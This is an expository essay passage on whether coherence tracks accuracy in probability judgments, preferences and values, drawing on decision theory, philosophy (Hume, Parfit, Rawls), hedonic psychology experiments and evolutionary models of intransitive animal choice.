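People who imagine more cases should be both more coherent and more accurate. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 82 people from an online panel and 186 experienced poker players. Participants estimated how often three cards dealt from a deck would show certain patterns, such as all being the same suit. They also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls.

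The researchers measured coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another, because noise alone can create a correlation when both scores come from the same answers. Suppose everyone had Laura's mistaken belief and her amount of noise, so that nobody was a better judge than anyone else. If the noise followed a normal curve, squared incoherence and squared error on her two questions would still correlate at about 0.24. Without the mistaken belief, the correlation would be 0.71.

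Even when separate questions measured coherence and accuracy, more coherent people tended to be more accurate. Of the 30 correlations for each group, 27 were significantly positive among the poker players, 25 among novices and 16 among occasional players. Knowledge of poker doesn't seem to explain this, since the link also appeared among novices and the poker players did no better with cards than with balls. However, 93% of the poker players noticed that the two tasks were the same or very similar, so they may have used what they knew about cards to answer the questions about balls.

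In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues reproduced the pattern by assuming that some people imagine one case and others imagine ten. When they applied the same assumptions to the economists who answered questions about prostate cancer, the expected correlation was only 0.09, which a study of that size would have had a 21% chance of detecting.

This shows that the economists' result is compatible with a real link between coherence and accuracy, but the simulation leaves out an important source of error. The simulated people draw their imagined cases from the true probabilities, so none of them has a mistaken belief like Nina's. Real people may get their impression of prostate cancer from a few alarming stories, and imagining more cases won't correct it. Zhu and colleagues accept that expertise can correct such impressions without making a person more coherent, and they cite a study in which doctors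 with more expertise were more accurate but no more coherent.

### Do beliefs that support one another tend to be true?

Philosophers who study knowledge often use "coherence" in a stronger sense, to mean that claims support one another. *Why Coherence Matters* gives the example of two claims about a man, that he speaks Italian and that he owns a copy of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. Neither follows from the other, but each makes the other more likely. The question is whether claims that cohere in this way are more likely to be true.

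Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of such support can guarantee this. They considered equally reliable witnesses who each report one claim in a story and respond only to the truth of that claim. When comparing two stories, Bovens and Hartmann kept the same witness reliability and the same probability that the whole story was true before anyone spoke.

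Suppose two stories each contain three claims and have a 10% chance of being entirely true. They differ in how many claims are likely to be false if the story is not entirely true. A weak witness is twice as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a strong witness is ten times as likely.

| | All true | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, after weak witnesses | All true, after strong witnesses |
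|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 31% | 77% |
| Story B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 29% | 85% |

The last two columns come from multiplying each probability by 1/2 or 1/10 for every false claim, then dividing the figure for "all true" by the new total. Story A is more probable after weak witnesses, and story B after strong ones. A measure of coherence that depends only on the claims must rank the stories the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

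In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson reached a similar result for two independent witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness either knows the truth or is guessing, and a guesser's chance of making the claim equals its prior probability. Olsson kept the share of reliable witnesses fixed in each comparison and varied the claim's prior probability. If half of all witnesses know the truth, agreement raises the probability of a claim from 1% to about 99%, or from 90% to about 98%. If only one witness in ten knows the truth, agreement raises the same starting probabilities to about 60% and 92%. Olsson concluded that if a measure gives such cases different degrees of coherence, the more coherent case will not always be the one with the more probable claim.

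Staffan Angere replied in papers from 2007 and 2008 that coherence can still be a useful rule of thumb. In his computer simulations, the more coherent set of claims was usually the more probable one for almost all the measures of coherence philosophers had proposed. This is a good reason not to ignore coherence altogether, though how often the rule works depends on which cases the simulation includes. *Why Coherence Matters* also evaluates measures by how well they track the truth, and proposes a new one that does particularly well.

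All of this concerns witnesses who form their reports independently, but one person's beliefs are seldom independent of one another. Nina may believe that the bill will pass, that the senator's allies will vote for it and that its opponents are about to give up. These beliefs support one another, but if she inferred them all from her mistake about the senator, their agreement is no evidence that the bill will pass.

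## Can preferences and values be judged by correspondence?

Nina believes that parliament will pass a bill, and she wants it to. The vote will show whether her belief was correct, but not whether she was right to want the bill to pass. Her belief is supposed to match what parliament does, but it isn't clear what her preference should match. If there is nothing for it to match, then her preference can't be inaccurate, and it may be open to criticism only for clashing with her other preferences.

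The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that desires can't be judged by correspondence in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739. A belief can be wrong because it represents something, but a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, no more represents something than being thirsty or five feet tall does. Hume allowed that people loosely call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit that she wrongly expects to taste delicious, or when it leads her to choose means that won't work. Even then, he thought, the mistake is in the belief, and she will stop wanting the fruit once she learns what it tastes like. If she has made no such mistake, her preference isn't contrary to reason, even if she would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch her finger.

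Hume didn't require desires to be coherent either. Savage's axioms add that requirement but don't determine what a person should want. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss an example from Savage's 1954 book, based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. A person who will receive one of 100 numbered lottery tickets at random chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4.

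| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gamble 1 as in Gamble 2, and the same in Gamble 3 as in Gamble 4. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4. The axioms therefore require people to choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. Savage was first drawn to 1 and 4, then switched from 4 to 3. The axioms don't favour this correction over switching from 1 to 2, which would have made him just as coherent.

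### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, and he doesn't think Tuesdays are special in any other way. Parfit thought the man's attitude was clearly irrational.

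A critic who relies on coherence could object that this man changes his mind every week, because on Tuesdays he cares about that day's pain in the normal way. On Monday he might pay $10 to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, when the hospital has no anaesthetic, and on Tuesday morning he would pay another $10 to move it back. The objection no longer applies if we change the story so that he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. He will then never want to undo his choice, and his preferences can obey all the axioms, with a utility function that gives no weight to pain on Tuesdays.

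According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street argued that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays doesn't seem so irrational when we imagine him in detail. She called him Indy and supposed that he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. He may not really suffer on Tuesdays, so it makes sense for him to schedule his operations then.

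The reply is that this changes the example, because Indy's Tuesdays now feel different from his other days. Parfit's own account of pain supports this reply. He held in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book, that pain, in the sense that matters, is an experience people don't want while they are having it, so Indy's calm Tuesdays would contain little such pain.

To restore the original problem, the reply has Indy choose between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. One will give him intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he doesn't feel detached. The other will give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays but doesn't usually have any. If he picks Tuesday, his detachment no longer explains his choice, and he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

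A follower of Hume can accept all this and still say that Indy is strange but not irrational. People who call him irrational are judging his preferences by an external standard, though the example doesn't prove that such a standard exists. Accusing him of treating identical pains differently isn't enough, because he can reply that pain on a Tuesday and pain on a Wednesday are different outcomes. The guest who left the last apple used the same kind of defence. We can accept it from the guest and reject it from Indy only if we judge that manners matter and the day of the week doesn't.

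Ecological rationality doesn't provide that judgment, because it measures success by a person's own goals, and Indy is very good at achieving his. It can evaluate a goal that serves a further one, such as saving money to retire early, but not goals held for their own sake. A researcher could use biological fitness as the final measure, but few people judge how well their lives go by how many descendants they leave.

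### Experienced utility

*What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* divides theories of well-being into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Each kind suggests a standard for judging preferences.

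Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, developed the hedonistic standard, returning to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's use of "utility" for pleasure and pain. They distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad the outcome feels. In their example, a man with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he has no preference between them. His choices are coherent, but he would be better off if he always used the toaster that doesn't shock him.

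To measure the experienced utility of an episode, a researcher asks people to rate how they feel from moment to moment and adds up the ratings over time, so an unpleasant hour counts for more than an equally unpleasant minute. Kahneman and his co-authors show that adding up the ratings follows from a few rules, if equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in feeling. One rule is that a neutral period adds nothing, and another is that making a moment feel better never makes the whole episode worse. Even this external standard therefore needs rules of coherence to combine moments into a total.

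*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) provides the best evidence that people's choices can fail this standard. In the experiment, 32 male students put each hand in painfully cold water, one hand at a time. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C. Half the students had the short trial first, and half the long one. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

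The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 participants chose to repeat the long one. In a second version without moment-to-moment ratings, 24 of 37 did.

The ratings suggest why. During the extra half minute, the pain of 21 students fell by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 14, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of them chose the long trial. Only five of the 11 students whose pain fell less or not at all chose it. Several such studies have found that people remember an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. If the worst pain was 8.5, this rule gives the short trial a score of 8.5 and the long trial about 6.5, although the long trial added 30 seconds of pain.

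Something similar happened to patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. In a study of 682 patients, doctors left the tube in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before. On average, the patients who had the extra minute remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did.

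### What a hedonist and Hume can agree on

The students' choice looks like a mistake even to someone who doesn't accept hedonism. They took their hands out as soon as they could, so they apparently wanted less pain. After choosing, they tended to say that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst, and both claims were false. In unpublished experiments, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. Hume could therefore say that the students had an ordinary desire to avoid pain and a false belief about how to satisfy it.

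Researchers can test beliefs about enjoyment in the same way as forecasts of rain. In a 1992 study by Kahneman and Jackie Snell, people failed to predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of repeated eating or listening. People also tend to underestimate how much others get used to major changes in their lives, such as winning the lottery or losing the use of their legs.

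A person can also choose the wrong means to an end without raising any question about their values. Infante and colleagues give the example of households that buy the same energy from different suppliers, many of which fail to choose the cheapest supplier when prices are complicated. If a household wants to pay less and the supplies differ only in price, anyone who knows how much energy it uses can work out which contract it should have chosen.

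These tests are uncontroversial because they take the person's aim for granted. Suppose Paula gets tested for an incurable genetic disease, though she correctly expects the result to make her miserable. If experienced utility is the only standard, she has chosen badly. But she may want to know the truth and plan her life around it, and she has no false belief about how she will feel. To call her choice a mistake, we would need to show that enjoyment matters more than knowing the truth.

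In 1997, Kahneman and colleagues said their measure applies only where a separate value judgment makes experience the relevant standard. They didn't endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are all that matters. The measure also adds up experience without regard to order, so a holiday that starts badly and ends well gets the same score as one with the same experiences in reverse order. Ariely and Loewenstein cite evidence from many areas, including payments and holidays, that people prefer things to improve over time. Someone who knowingly chooses the holiday with the better ending may care about more than the total.

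The measure has a practical problem too. *Back to Kahneman* argues that it may apply to few episodes, because the ratings must capture everything relevant about how an episode feels, and the episode must be independent of others in the person's life. These conditions are more plausible for a minute in cold water than for a marriage.

### Preferences that people construct

The desire-fulfilment standard faces a different problem, because people may not have a definite preference until someone asks for one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic came to this view through their work on preference reversals. They thought that when people set a price for a bet, they start from the prize and don't adjust enough for the chance of winning it. When people choose between two bets, they pay more attention to the chances. Helen, who preferred the safer ticket but put a higher price on the long shot, may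 have come up with one answer when the trader asked for a price and another when he asked her to choose, without consulting any ranking of the two tickets. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a large collection of research on this idea, *The Construction of Preference* (2006).

Infante and colleagues describe two experiments that fit it. In 1990, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students at what amounts they would choose money over a mug. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The usual explanation is that people give more weight to losing a mug than to gaining one.

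In the other experiment, from 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack to receive at a set time one week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as chocolate bars more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. Their hunger when they chose was a poor guide to what they would want a week later.

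Such evidence makes correspondence harder to apply. If a student had no settled value for the mug, neither $7.12 nor $3.12 can be an accurate report of it. A researcher could ask which snack a worker enjoys more or which is healthier, but this would judge the choice by enjoyment or health rather than by what the worker really prefers.

It also makes coherence less informative. Suppose Oscar would want $7 for a mug he owns, but would choose $3 over a mug he doesn't own. He can make these answers agree at $3, at $7 or anywhere in between. If he always thought like a seller, he would be consistent, but only because he stuck to one way of answering. Coherence would still protect him from a trader who could exploit the difference, but it doesn't show what the mug is worth to him.

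Most people prefer less pain to more and a lower bill to a higher one, however a researcher asks, so not every preference is constructed in response to a question. The evidence that people construct preferences when asked is strongest when they must compare things that are hard to compare, such as a mug and money, or a pleasant taste now and better health later. According to Thoma (2020), evidence that no single set of preferences can explain people's choices is an important challenge to the usual way economists measure welfare.

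### Corrected preferences

Many economists respond by trying to correct people's preferences before using them to measure well-being. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who want governments and companies to "nudge" people towards better choices, compare what people choose with what they would have chosen if they had paid full attention, known everything relevant, reasoned perfectly and had complete self-control. This standard works well when someone with a nut allergy orders a dish without knowing it contains nuts. Someone who stops her isn't imposing his own values, because she would have chosen differently if she had known.

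Infante and colleagues object that a person may have no definite preference even after errors in reasoning are removed. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is more prominently displayed. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning ability and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But he still has to weigh pleasure against health, and Joe's feelings may not settle how. If they don't, Joe has no corrected preference for the cafeteria's manager to satisfy.

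Infante and his co-authors think that economists who assume an answer exists are picturing a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Removing the shell is supposed to reveal the agent's coherent preferences. They see no basis in psychology for this picture. There is little reason to expect slow, conscious reasoning, which some economists might identify with the inner agent, to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. Conscious reasoning evolved later than automatic thought and may mainly support it.

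The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar and always regrets it. Her concern and regret are good evidence that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational, whatever goes on inside her mind. The argument is persuasive in her case because most of her attitudes favor the same choice, but it doesn't help with Joe, who has no regret.

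*The Econ within or the Econ above* makes Hausman's idea more precise by defining a person's corrected preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This closely resembles coherentizing a forecast, but without the guaranteed improvement that Clara got. We can't score Oscar's price for a mug against any outcome, so no theorem shows that settling on $5 will make him better off than settling on $3 or $7.

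Several coherent sets of preferences may also be equally close. The paper addresses this problem, and doubts about whether hypothetical preferences matter, by treating corrected preferences as evidence about well-being rather than as what well-being consists of. This is reasonable, but it brings in an outside standard because it relies on common beliefs about what is good for people.

Another difficulty is that people can be informed in different ways. Kahneman and colleagues asked in 1993 whether a doctor may prolong a painful procedure with a less painful ending just to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree if the doctor only described the idea, but most of those who had experienced both versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. Experience usually makes a preference better informed, but here it leads people to choose more pain. Kahneman and his co-authors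 thought there might be no straightforward answer to which preference the doctor should respect.

Correction wouldn't change Indy's preference either, because he already knows everything about his pain, pays full attention and has excellent self-control. He still chooses to suffer on Tuesday.

### Standards that don't depend on what people want

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in city squares and on lawns. Suppose he knows all his other options, plans his counting efficiently and enjoys every minute. He is coherent, informed and successful, and he scores well on experienced utility. Many people still feel his life is missing something. Objective list theories explain why, because the list usually includes goods such as friendship and knowledge. They can also explain what is wrong with Indy's preferences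 if avoiding suffering is on the list.

Rawls accepted that counting blades of grass was good for the man in his example. An objective list theorist who disagrees has to say what belongs on the list and how much each item counts, and no measurement can settle either question. A researcher can find out how many friends the man has, but not whether having one friend would be better for him than a thousand hours of happily counting grass.

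Moral realists make the broader claim that some value judgments are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the belief that cruelty is wrong can be accurate in the same sense as a belief about rain. A person's preferences could then be mistaken if they favour what is in fact worse. This is the most direct way to apply correspondence to values, and it fits how people argue about morality, since someone who says that slavery was always wrong usually means more than that she dislikes it.

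Moral claims are hard to check because nobody can observe moral facts the way a forecaster observes rain, and people who agree on every other fact still disagree about values. In a 2006 paper, Street added a reason to doubt that people's moral intuitions would track such facts. Natural selection shaped many basic human values, such as caring for one's own children. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those values to be right. A realist could say instead that selection favoured people who saw the moral truth, but Street thought it more likely that people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for them was good. Realists have replied that careful reasoning can correct what evolution gave us, but such reasoning has to start from some of the same values.

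### Reflective equilibrium

Because nobody can check values directly, philosophers usually test them against one another. Rawls called the goal of this process *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with the moral judgments she is most confident about and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up whichever seems less credible, and continues until her principles and judgments agree. Rawls also wanted her to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, so that she doesn't just make her initial opinions consistent.

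Savage did something like this when he changed his mind about Gamble 4. He found his axiom more convincing than his first reaction to the gambles. Allais kept the reaction and rejected the axiom. Both reached a coherent position, in the sense that each man's principles agreed with his own judgments.

In reflective equilibrium, unlike in betting, coherence serves as evidence about which values are right. The obvious objection is that a consistent bigot can pass this test. Suppose a landlord refuses to rent to members of an ethnic group because he believes they don't pay on time. Rent records can show that they do, and he may then have to change his policy. If his reason is instead that he thinks less of them, and he applies this view in all his decisions, the records are irrelevant and he may have nothing to correct. Someone could also reach equilibrium by adopting the principle that suffering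 is bad except on Tuesdays.

The method still has some use despite this objection. Prejudices often depend on false claims about the people they concern, and we can check those claims against the facts. The landlord may also believe that it is unfair for others to judge him by his ancestry. If so, he has to name a relevant difference between the cases or give up one of his views. But this argument doesn't work against a landlord who would accept the same treatment for himself.

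The agreement of Olsson's witnesses made a claim more probable only because each of them had some chance of knowing the truth. Moral judgments that fit together are therefore evidence about values only if they were already somewhat reliable, and coherence can't show that they were. The method also needs these judgments to be partly independent. A landlord who learned all his moral views from the same prejudiced family has, in effect, heard from one witness many times. He would learn more by asking people with different upbringings, including the tenants he turns away.

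## Does natural selection produce coherent choosers?

Natural selection might make people's choices consistent, because animals that choose badly leave fewer descendants. The argument that it would make people's values true is weaker, and Street doubted it.

Suppose birds differ in how they choose among feeding sites, and chicks inherit their parents' way of choosing. Birds whose choices lead to more surviving chicks become more common, until nearly all birds choose the site that leads to the most. Such birds can't prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, because if B brings more surviving chicks than A, and C brings more than B, then C brings more than A. According to *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017), selection and rational choice both maximize something, so we would expect evolved organisms to choose rationally.

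It sometimes does. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) tested male fruit flies' preferences among females from several genetically uniform lines. The males ranked the lines consistently, so that if they preferred line A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C. These preferences helped them produce more offspring.

The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik pointed out in 2006 that "rational" has three meanings in such discussions. For economists, an animal is rational if its choices are consistent enough for a single utility function to explain them. Biologists call it rational if, in the circumstances where its species evolved, its behaviour maximizes its fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants it and its relatives leave. Philosophers and psychologists call it rational if its beliefs and actions come from good reasoning.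 A plant that grows towards the light may be rational in the biologist's sense, though it doesn't reason.

According to the argument about the birds, animals that are rational in the biologist's sense will also be rational in the economist's. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, discuss a counterexample from Kacelnik and two colleagues. Animals sometimes try a food source that currently gives less, to check whether it has improved. Their choices can look intransitive, but an animal that never checked would miss any improvement.

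### A circle that leads to more offspring

*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that maximizing fitness can produce intransitive choices. In its model, an animal chooses among feeding sites that differ in food and danger, and it can store at most 40 units of energy. When only sites A and B are available, it should choose B if it has 38 units or fewer. Yet its best policy can also be to choose C over B and A over C. Arkes and colleagues use this kind of result to argue against coherence as a general standard.

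Houston and his co-authors explain that a site the animal isn't using can be insurance against a run of bad luck. A smaller example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a bird wakes each morning either well fed or hungry, and lays one egg if she is well fed. She then spends the day at one site. If she finds food, she is well fed the next morning. If she doesn't, she goes from well fed to hungry, or from hungry to dead.

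| Site | Chance that a predator kills her | Chance of food if she survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% |
| B | 5% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 100% |

The same two sites are available throughout her life. When she is hungry, she should go wherever she is most likely to survive and eat that day. Her chance of doing both is 20% at A, 38% at B and 90% at C.

Her best choice when well fed depends on where she can go if she gets hungry. Suppose she can go to A or C. If she goes to A when well fed, she has a 20% chance of eating that day. Otherwise she wakes up hungry, goes to C and has a 90% chance of recovering. Her chance of laying another egg is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. If she always goes to C, the chance is 0.9. If this chance is p, she lays 1/(1 − p) eggs on average, counting today's.

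| Sites available | Site when well fed | Site when hungry | Chance of another egg | Average eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | 50.4% | 2.0 |
| A and B | B | B | 59.7% | 2.5 |
| B and C | B | C | 89.3% | 9.3 |
| B and C | C | C | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| A and C | A | C | 92.0% | 12.5 |
| A and C | C | C | 90.0% | 10.0 |

When well fed, she should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Site A is safe but has little food, so it is a good choice only if she can rely on C in an emergency.

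If all three sites are available, she should go to A when well fed and C when hungry. Adding C therefore makes her switch from B to A on mornings when she is well fed, even though she doesn't go to C then. This breaks the same axiom that Mr. Polite broke when he left the last apple.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, modelled an animal that tries to gain food as fast as possible. They found that it can have circular preferences, choosing food A over B, B over C, and C over A. This happens because foods take different times to eat, and because the foods on offer now can indicate what will be available soon.

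Suppose a berry gives a bird 4 calories and takes one minute to eat, a nut gives 7 and takes two, and a snail gives 9 and takes three. The bird usually gets 1 calorie a minute from searching for other food. She should choose the nut over the berry, because the nut gives 7 calories in two minutes, while the berry and a minute of searching give 5. She should also choose the snail over the nut, because the snail gives 9 calories in three minutes, while the nut and a minute of searching give 8. But suppose she finds berries and snails together only in rich places, where searching gives 3 calories a minute. There she should choose the berry over the snail, because the berry and two minutes of searching give 10 calories, while the snail gives 9.

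The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies the same reasoning to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Some houses take longer to renovate than others, so which of two houses is the better buy may depend on what else is for sale.

### Did the animal really choose in a circle?

The economist Herbert Gintis wasn't surprised by these results. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), he said the choices seem to break the axioms only because there are really more than three options. The bird with the feeding sites is choosing among plans, such as "A when well fed and C when hungry". The average number of eggs ranks all the plans in one order, so her preferences among plans are transitive. A trader could turn her into a money pump only by taking away a site he had led her to rely on.

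Gintis is right about these models. They show that selection can produce choices that look inconsistent to an observer who leaves out the future, but not that selection favours inconsistent preferences among whole plans.

But if we always allowed this reply, it could make any behaviour consistent with transitivity. The car buyer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If we treat "car A when the alternative is B" and "car A when the alternative is C" as different options, and do the same for cars B and C, her three choices involve six options. No option appears twice, so her preferences can't form a circle.

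Biologists can limit such redescriptions by requiring that the difference affect the number of offspring. Going to A when well fed leads to 12.5 eggs if C is available for emergencies and 2.0 if B is, so these are different options. A researcher should also say in advance which difference matters, then remove it and see whether the animal becomes consistent.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* describes such a test with starlings. Adding a poor third option changed how the birds chose between the other two. But animals learn about their options by experiencing them, so training with different sets of options can leave them in different states, such as more or less hungry. The third option had an effect only when the birds' states differed between tests. Latty, a behavioural ecologist, told Nature News that researchers could test the 2014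 model in a similar way by training animals to look for foods with different chances of disappearing and reappearing.

A preference that evolved because it was useful in the wild may still lead to poor results in the laboratory. *Irrational choice and the value of information* reports that starlings preferred an option that gave them food less often if it told them early whether food was coming, even though they couldn't use this information to get more food. One explanation is that in the wild, a bird that learns early that no food is coming can leave and search elsewhere. The preference disappeared when the signal came only just before the outcome, which fits this explanation.

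### Experiments with a third option

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain. It grows towards food and avoids light. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it two foods, one in bright light and one with less oatmeal in the dark, and it chose each about equally often. When they added a third food, also in the dark and with even less oatmeal, the slime mould chose the better of the two dark foods about three times as often as the one in the light. Yet when it chose between two foods at a time, its preferences were transitive.

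The worm *C. elegans* failed two kinds of test of coherent choice. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred one odour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Their two-to-one preference between two odours also reversed when another odour was added, even though they chose the added odour only about 10% of the time.

A group's choices can form a circle even when each individual's preferences are coherent. If a third of the worms rank three odours ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, two thirds will prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The researchers report that such differences between worms didn't cause the circle they found. They trace the incoherence to the way odours affect one another's signals within single sensory neurons, so it may be a side effect of how a very small nervous system works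 rather than a useful strategy.

Results for other animals are mixed. Gray jays collecting food to store preferred one raisin a short way into a tube to two raisins further in, and two raisins to three that were further in still, but none preferred the single raisin to the three. Starlings choosing among feeding options with more or less variable amounts of food showed no overall violation of transitivity. The monkeys in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* made circular choices when they were full and more consistent ones when they were hungry. Perhaps consistency matters less to a full monkey because choosing the wrong snack does it little harm.

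Inconsistent choices in a laboratory are weak evidence about how well animals choose in the wild. Houston, McNamara and Steer point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules for choosing may all do well where they evolved, while some do very badly in a new environment. Selection would have had little effect on how a rule works in situations the animal's ancestors never met.

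Animals also can't choose by counting their future descendants. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, argue that fitness takes longer than a lifetime to measure, so organisms need more immediate guides that allow them to learn. Guides such as hunger and fear may lead an animal to choose well on average without making all its choices consistent with each other.

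### Useful beliefs and true beliefs

Beliefs affect reproduction only through what an animal does, so selection should favour accuracy only where accurate beliefs lead to better actions. Donald Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and their colleagues think accurate perceptions seldom do. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), they compared two strategies. A "truth" perceiver works out the most probable state of the world and acts as if that state were certain. A "fitness" perceiver sees only which action has the highest expected payoff.

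They proved that the fitness perceiver never does worse on average. Across all possible payoffs and starting probabilities, the chance that it does strictly better is at least

(n − 3) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of different perceptions the animal can have. With 100 possible perceptions, the chance is at least 98%. Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide how the machine works.

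The proof understates the value of accurate perception. Suppose a berry has a 60% chance of being edible and a 40% chance of being poisonous. Eating it would add 10 units to a bird's fitness if it is edible and subtract 50 if it is poisonous. A bird that sees the berry as edible will eat it and lose 14 units on average. A bird that sees only "don't eat" will leave it alone, but so will a bird that accurately judges the berry 40% likely to be poisonous and weighs the possible gain and loss. The first bird does badly because it treats a 60% chance as a certainty, not because it is too accurate.

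In 2022, Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and Scholl raised another objection, that animals' goals change. If a deer perceives only how good a pool is for drinking, that doesn't help it wade across, but perceiving the pool's size and depth helps with both tasks. In their simulations, accurate perception did best when one perceptual system had to serve many goals. This seems to be the main reason to expect selection to favour accuracy in animals that do many different things.

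Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett asked in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009) whether natural selection ever favours false beliefs because they are false, or whether such beliefs are only by-products of a mind that is imperfect or has limited resources. Many supposed examples show only that cautious actions are useful. If a snake bite would be 1,000 times as bad for a hiker as a sidestep, she should avoid any crooked stick that has more than a 0.1% chance of being a snake, but she doesn't need to believe it is a snake to do that.

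McKay and Dennett thought the best candidates for false beliefs favored by natural selection were positive illusions, such as people overrating their own abilities and prospects. These might help someone persist with a difficult task or cope with an illness. Critics have questioned how common such illusions are. Harris and Hahn argued in 2011 that the usual way of measuring optimism can find it where there is none. Suppose 10 people in 100 will get a disease, and each person knows whether they will. Ninety people will correctly say that their risk is below average. A researcher who expects the answers to balance out will conclude that the group is too optimistic.

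Some useful beliefs may be false without being incoherent. Incoherent beliefs might help a patient if her optimism made her exercise more and her realism made her write a will, but that is speculation. Work on adaptive misbelief mainly gives us reason to doubt that selection makes people accurate.

### When an organism has one goal

The argument for coherent choosers assumes that selection maximizes a single quantity. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four versions of this idea and doubts that theory alone can establish any such general principle. He suggests looking for conditions under which particular traits maximize fitness, then checking whether those conditions held when the traits evolved.

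Fitness itself can be circular. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes a yeast lineage in which newer cells outcompeted their immediate predecessors but lost to a more distant ancestor. The cells carried a toxin-producing virus, and selection acted both on viruses competing inside each cell and on cells competing with one another.

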